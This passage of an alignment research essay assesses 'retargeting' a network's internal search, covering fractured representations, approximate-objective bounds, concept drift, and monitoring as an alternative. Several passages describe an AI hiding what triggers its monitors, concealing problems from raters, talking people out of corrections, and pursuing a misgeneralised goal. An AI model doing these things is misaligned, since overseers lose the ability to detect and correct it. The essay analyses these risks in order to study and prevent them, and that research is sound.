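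Hanna and Ameisen also found that the models do not use one planning mechanism for everything. A model may plan for "an" but not for a rhyme, perhaps because articles are common in its training text and training penalizes mistakes on them more. This counts against the second assumption of the retargeting proposal, at least for models of this size, because if planning consists of many separate mechanisms, researchers have no single search process to retarget.

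Larger models may be different, since planning improved with size across the Qwen-3 family. Training methods could also matter. During ordinary pretraining, a model predicts the next word of text someone else wrote, so it never has to continue from a sentence it planned badly. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own output, which Hanna and Ameisen suggest creates more pressure to plan.

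Goals that matter for safety will also be harder to find than planned words. A rhyme appears in one token, so researchers can trace back from that token to the features that caused it. A goal such as concealing a mistake might affect many sentences without appearing in any particular word. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a broader action, such as refusing a request. Researchers would find a direction in activation space that represents the action, then trace back from that direction to the features that caused the action.

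## What a failure of convergence would mean for retargeting

Retargeting can fail because of the planner or because of the concept that researchers give it. If they find no suitable concept, they won't make the edit and will know they need another method. But if they trust a faulty concept, they may give a capable system a bad goal. Wentworth similarly argues in *The Plan* that if nobody notices a problem in the first ten rounds of trial and error, they probably won't notice it in the next ten.

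### Models that share no concepts

If every network divided the world into different concepts, a researcher looking for the target concept would find nothing recognisable, and retargeting would fail at its first step. This would be easy to notice, because probes and steering directions transferred from one network to another would not work. Many do work at least partly, so current language models clearly share some concepts, but a given network could still lack the one a researcher needs.

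Researchers could try to build a missing concept from concepts the network already has. Suppose the goal is to keep at least one human alive, and the network has concepts of legs and feathers but not of humans. According to an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes replied with a plucked chicken. The researchers could add an exception for chickens, but a planner might then find another featherless biped that is easier to keep alive than a person.

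The work also grows quickly with the number of features needed. To pick one feature from a dictionary of 16,384, a researcher needs at least 14 yes-or-no answers. To pick the right set of 20, they need at least 219, and they would still have to work out how to combine the features.

### Concepts that machines share and people don't

Networks might share a concept that differs from the human one. Suppose many language models learn about consent mostly from signed forms, and their shared concept includes signing something without understanding it. A researcher could find the concept in one model, transfer it to ten others and see it work in all of them. The first step of retargeting would seem to have succeeded, although the concept was wrong.

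Comparing models, or using one to check another, would not reveal this. The researchers would have to think of cases in which the two concepts differ and ask people about them. If they missed the problem, every system they retargeted would make the same mistake.

People could sometimes repair the mismatch by learning the machines' concept, as the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's, well enough to see where it differs from their own. But they would have no equivalent of losing a chess game to show them that they had misunderstood it.

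### A concept in several pieces

A network may behave as if it had a single concept while using separate mechanisms in different situations. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores the same knowledge in several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because those mechanisms also affect unrelated behaviour. They contrast it with a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent things separate.

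The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. A small neural network drew each image by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning a colour. The breeding algorithm started with simple networks and gradually added neurons and connections. Users had no fixed target, and one line of descent happened to produce an image of a skull.

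Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, to draw the same skull. The two pictures are effectively identical. Because the inputs are positions in a picture, the researchers could draw every neuron's activation as an image and compare how the two networks built up the skull.

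In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network is a patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output. Changing one weight in the bred network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorts the picture and nearly always breaks its symmetry. The researchers found the same pattern with two other Picbreeder images.

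A simple formula shows why this matters for retargeting. Take

f(x) = k₁·max(0, x) + k₂·max(0, −x)

Suppose a network computes f(x) = k₁x for x ≥ 0 and f(x) = −k₂x for x < 0, which is the absolute value of x when k₁ = k₂ = 1. If the network stores the slope once, so that k₁ and k₂ are the same number, changing that number to 0.25 changes the function on both sides of zero. If it stores two copies and a researcher finds only k₁, the same edit gives f(1) = 0.25 but leaves f(−1) = 1. Similarly, a network might use one representation of the user's intention for programming requests and another for financial ones. A researcher could find the first, set it as the goal and see good results on programming, while the network kept pursuing a different goal on financial requests.

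In this case retargeting fails at the third step, even though the first appeared to succeed. Ordinary use would not reveal the problem beforehand. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations as largely invisible in observed data, because two networks can match on everything observed and still respond differently to an intervention. Researchers would have to make the edit and test it in many unrelated situations. They would also need some assurance that no important planning bypassed the part they edited.

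### Are real networks fractured?

The trained skull network might look disordered only because it was examined in the wrong units. Wentworth explains polysemantic neurons this way, but Kumar and colleagues suspect that they are a symptom of real disorder in the network. To check, they redrew the activations along their main directions of variation, and they also moved the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on choosing a unit. The trained network still looked fractured, and the bred one still produced meaningful variations. For these small networks, this is good evidence that the choice of units doesn't explain the disorder. But steering changes activations rather than weights, so a network could be fragile when its weights change and still have a usable direction for steering.

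The comparison also weakens one of Wentworth's reasons for optimism. He points out that evolved organisms contain a surprising amount of structure that people can understand, and expects trained networks to be similar. Picbreeder's evolved networks are also orderly, but when gradient descent trained a network to produce one of the same pictures, the result was disorderly. The order may therefore come partly from how a system developed and not only from what it represents.

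However, the skull network's training set was very unusual because it contained only one picture. The mouth never moved, so nothing rewarded the network for controlling it separately. Picbreeder's users probably favoured networks that produced interesting pictures when changed slightly. The breeding algorithm could also use mathematical functions that make symmetry easy, although Kumar and colleagues also found fracture in trained networks with standard components. They leave open whether training on more skulls, whether two or a trillion, would produce a unified concept.

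There are only hints that large models have fractured representations. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed with an ape's. These failures suggest separate mechanisms for similar tasks, but they come from a few attempts with old models, and there could be other explanations. Better performance by newer models doesn't rule out fracture, because the trained skull network performs perfectly despite being fractured. A concept spread over many sparse features doesn't prove that a network is fractured either, since the features change with the autoencoder's random seed.

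Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied how further training affects the two kinds of network. They built one network by hand to compute the absolute value of x symmetrically and trained another to match it. They then retrained both to change the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back, 20 times, using only non-negative inputs. The hand-built network kept the correct function for negative inputs much better, but only if the slope changed in small steps. It had no advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth wave that broke the symmetry.

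Three Picbreeder networks showed the same advantage over trained ones. Most of the new targets came from varying the Picbreeder networks' weights, which favoured those networks, but the skull network also did better with two targets that an image-editing model produced. Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more, which is a worrying sign for large models if they have much spare capacity.

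Researchers may have to repeat a retargeting edit throughout training, and these results suggest that an update in one situation could damage a fractured concept in others. Nobody has tested this on a network's goal. The results also suggest that gradient descent can produce better-organised concepts. Adding a penalty for treating mirror-image points differently reduced forgetting by 47 per cent in a task with a butterfly. But the researchers already knew the butterfly was roughly symmetric, and nobody has a comparable description of what the user wants.

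### When an approximate concept is good enough

Suppose researchers find a single, stable concept that is only slightly wrong. Wentworth's bound for approximate objectives covers this case, provided the error is small everywhere. To derive it, let U(p) be the true value of a plan p to the person who sets the goal, and let V(p) be its value according to the network's concept, never more than ε away from U(p). Let a be the plan that scores highest on V, and let b be the plan that is really best. Then

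U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

The first and third steps use the limit on the error, and the second holds because a has the highest score on V. The loss can reach 2ε. For example, if two plans are worth 10 and 8 and the network rates both at 9, then ε is 1, and the network may choose the plan worth 8, a loss of 2.

The proof requires the error to be small for every plan the network considers. For example, a gardener might want a healthy tree, and the network might have learned its concept of a healthy tree from photographs of trees with green leaves.

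| Plan | True value | Value by the network's concept |
|---|---|---|
| Water the tree weekly | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Treat its fungal infection | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Paint its leaves green | 1.0 | 9.5 |

If researchers test only the first two plans, they find no error above 0.3 and conclude that the network will lose at most 0.6. But the concept fails on painted leaves, which no photograph showed, so the network paints the tree and loses 7. The average score could still be good, because a thousand accurate ratings of ordinary plans would hide one very bad rating.

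The planner chooses the painted leaves because it searches for high scores, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the concept overrates it. Suppose the concept badly overrates one plan in a million. A planner that considers ten random plans has about one chance in 100,000 of meeting such a plan. With a million random plans, the chance is 63 per cent, and if such a plan appears, it will probably score highest. A concept that is safe in a weak planner can therefore be dangerous in one that considers many more plans.

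The two kinds of error also have different costs. The chain of inequalities can be rearranged as

U(b) − U(a) ≤ [V(a) − U(a)] + [U(b) − V(b)]

The loss is at most the amount by which V overrates the chosen plan plus the amount by which it underrates the best one. Underrating an unfamiliar plan therefore causes no loss unless that plan was the best available, while overrating one can be disastrous. If the network subtracted 3 points from any plan unlike its training examples, the painted leaves would score 6.5 and it would treat the infection. However, it would also reject many good new ideas, and it would need a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar plans.

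A reader of *The Plan* argued that some measures break when optimised because they can have causes other than the intended one. High grades can come from intelligence, but also from cheating or memorising, so rewarding grades encourages all three. The pressure in a box of gas, by contrast, has a few known causes and no hidden ones. By this reasoning, green leaves are a poor measure of a tree's health because paint can also make leaves green. Researchers could look for such alternative causes before trusting a concept, although they might not think of them all.

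Wentworth's example of a measure that does not break is mutual information, the number of bits that one signal carries about another. Suppose engineers want a device to leak nothing about an internal signal X, which is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, so they ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with X. If the leaked signal is X², the correlation is zero, but anyone who sees it can tell whether X was 0, which gives them about 0.92 bits of information about X. If the mutual information were zero, nobody could learn anything about X from the leaked signal. This shows that people can find definitions that withstand heavy optimisation. It is weaker evidence that a network will learn such definitions in training, because its concepts only need to work on the training data.

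In this failure, every step of retargeting seems to succeed, and the problem appears later, when the system is used on something new. For instance, some of the models of crystals did badly on unfamiliar molecules, though a chemist could check their answers. The gardener will find out when the tree dies. The network's output will not indicate a problem, because the tree still fits the network's concept of excellent health.

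### When the network keeps learning

A concept can also change after researchers use it to set a goal. Suppose they give a network the goal of protecting fish while its concept of fish still includes whales. The network later learns that whales are mammals and divides the concept in two. Its goal might then cover only true fish, or every large animal in the sea, or the old category. All three agree with the original goal on the cases anyone tested.

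A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires, so a pointer to that concept may not determine what the network should do once it can make finer distinctions. Some alignment researchers call this the pointer resolution problem. Perfect interpretability tools would not solve it by themselves, because when the network is retargeted, it contains nothing more precise to point to.

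Wentworth expects natural abstractions to be stable when an agent's lower-level picture of the world changes. The natural latent theorem partly supports this, because a natural latent remains a function of any new variables that explain the same observations. A more knowledgeable network could therefore still work out what it used to classify as a fish. But the theorem does not show whether the network's goal will still be defined in terms of the old category. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth says that the AI should probably be competent enough to handle such shifts well, because otherwise the target may break down.

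Researchers could reduce the problem by retargeting repeatedly as the network learns, or by making the target part of the training signal so that the network refines the concept as its other abilities improve. In either case, they would need their own specification of the target to decide whether whales still count. They would also have to notice that a concept had split, even if all their old tests still passed.

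### A target that is not a natural concept

Researchers might understand a network's concepts perfectly and still find that the target is not among them. The first step of retargeting then fails, and better tools cannot fix it. Human values are the most disputed case.

Common methods of searching a model for a concept nearly always return something, so a failure of convergence might not be obvious. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can generally separate up to 4,097 examples perfectly, whatever labels a researcher gives them. Someone who labelled a few thousand actions "good" or "bad" by tossing a coin would get a "goodness" direction that fitted every label. Testing on new examples would expose that mistake, but it might not expose a direction that tracked a rough mixture of politeness, legality and popularity and predicted most people's labels.

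Wentworth met a similar problem when he looked for a simple probabilistic model embedded in a set of equations that describe how *E. coli* move in response to chemicals. The calculation was extremely unstable, which he attributes to a definition of an embedded model that left the match badly underdetermined. The definition evidently lacked some of the constraints that people rely on when they say that a system models its surroundings.

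A better test is to train several probes on separate sets of examples and compare them on unusual cases. The probes should mostly agree if the target is a natural concept, and start to disagree if each has found a different mixture. This would catch many false discoveries, but not an error that all the labels share.

### Falling back on an easier target

If human values are not a natural concept, researchers could instead target the user's intention or corrigibility. Wentworth considers the user's intention easier to express in a network's concepts. But the network's version of either concept could still be scattered, differ from people's version, or fail in unfamiliar situations. For example, a network might treat a user's agreement as consent even when it had misled the user.

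Corrigibility leaves room for later corrections only if the system applies the concept properly when its other goals are going wrong. If the system counts talking people out of a correction as letting them decide, corrigibility fails as a safeguard.

The user's intention has another drawback as a target. People are often mistaken about what is good for them, and a system that follows their intentions perfectly would preserve those mistakes. *The Plan* describes someone who says they love something that makes them miserable, so an AI that provides it gets praise and provides more. Wentworth doesn't consider this problem deadly in itself, but he thinks it is hard to fix by trial and error because the person may never notice.

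### Fitting a new translation for each model

If a concept does not carry over between networks, researchers can look for it separately in each one. They would collect labelled examples, fit a probe or a map to human judgements, and check that editing the representation they find has the intended effect. This could work even if every network arranged its concepts differently.

A reader of *The Plan* used an example from biology to give a reason to expect such differences. A fish's fins and a dolphin's flippers do similar jobs, but a fin is a set of rays with its muscles inside the body, while a flipper evolved from a leg and contains finger bones. Both animals needed a way to steer in water, but more than one design could provide it. Similarly, training may ensure that a network can work out what a user wants without determining where or how it does so.

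The main problem is that researchers would have to repeat the search and the tests for every new model, and probably after every substantial period of further training. The hardest tests concern unfamiliar situations, where human judgements are slow to collect and least reliable. A company in a hurry to release a model might skip these tests.

### Oversight with incomplete tools

Shah objected to retargeting because alternatives such as debate benefit even from tools that reveal only part of what a network is doing. This advantage could be large when a concept is scattered. Suppose a network has ten separate representations of pathogens, and researchers have an independent 80 per cent chance of finding each. They have about an 11 per cent chance of finding all ten, which a complete edit would require. But if a dangerous plan activates three of the representations, researchers have a more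 than 99 per cent chance of recognising at least one.

Monitoring also has drawbacks. Innocent requests about medicine would activate representations of pathogens too, so someone would have to investigate many false alarms. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that tools that put activations into words can report thoughts the network never had. If developers train a network to avoid alarms, it may learn to hide whatever sets them off. *The Plan* makes the same complaint about training on human feedback, which rewards a system for hiding problems from its raters.

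More fundamentally, monitoring does not change the network's goal, so researchers might stop one harmful plan and then have to catch the next. Shah conceded that, on some assumptions, evidence as weak as knowing which neurons are active might not reduce the risk of catastrophe at all. Still, monitoring that sometimes gives a warning is better than an edit that wrongly appears complete.

### Would failure hurt other methods too?

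Wentworth replied that rival schemes would run into trouble too, partly because he thought interpretability as a whole could easily fail if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false. The strength of this reply depends on how the hypothesis fails.

The objection to retargeting is strongest when machines and people have different concepts, or when a concept fails on unfamiliar plans. These problems are not specific to retargeting. A developer who trains a system with a learned model of human approval also relies on an approximate concept, and the 2ε argument applies to that model as well as to an edited goal. In debate, a judge may misunderstand what the debaters mean by "harm" or "consent".

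The reply is much weaker if concepts are scattered, because scattering would ruin an edit but leave many useful warning signs. It is also weak if networks share no concepts with each other, because debate and human feedback can continue without any interpretability tools, though less effectively. Even where all the methods suffer equally, this is a reason not to prefer the rivals, but it does not make retargeting work.

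### Would the system be less dangerous?

Wentworth's other reply is that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. This doesn't apply to a system that has retargetable search but uses concepts unfamiliar to people. AlphaZero, for example, planned extremely well with concepts that the grandmasters had to learn from it.

The reply has more support if concepts are scattered. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to be worst in its effects where training data are sparse, such as at the frontiers of knowledge. A badly fractured system might be poor at inventing a new weapon or coping with a situation that nobody has written about. But it could still be highly competent at anything its training covered thoroughly, and much of that could be harmful.

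The reply fails most clearly when a system's goal goes wrong in a new situation while its abilities carry over. The network in the gardening example correctly predicts how the tree will look after painting, and may be very good at painting. In a small but real case, the maze agent headed for the corner instead of the cheese and got there without difficulty.
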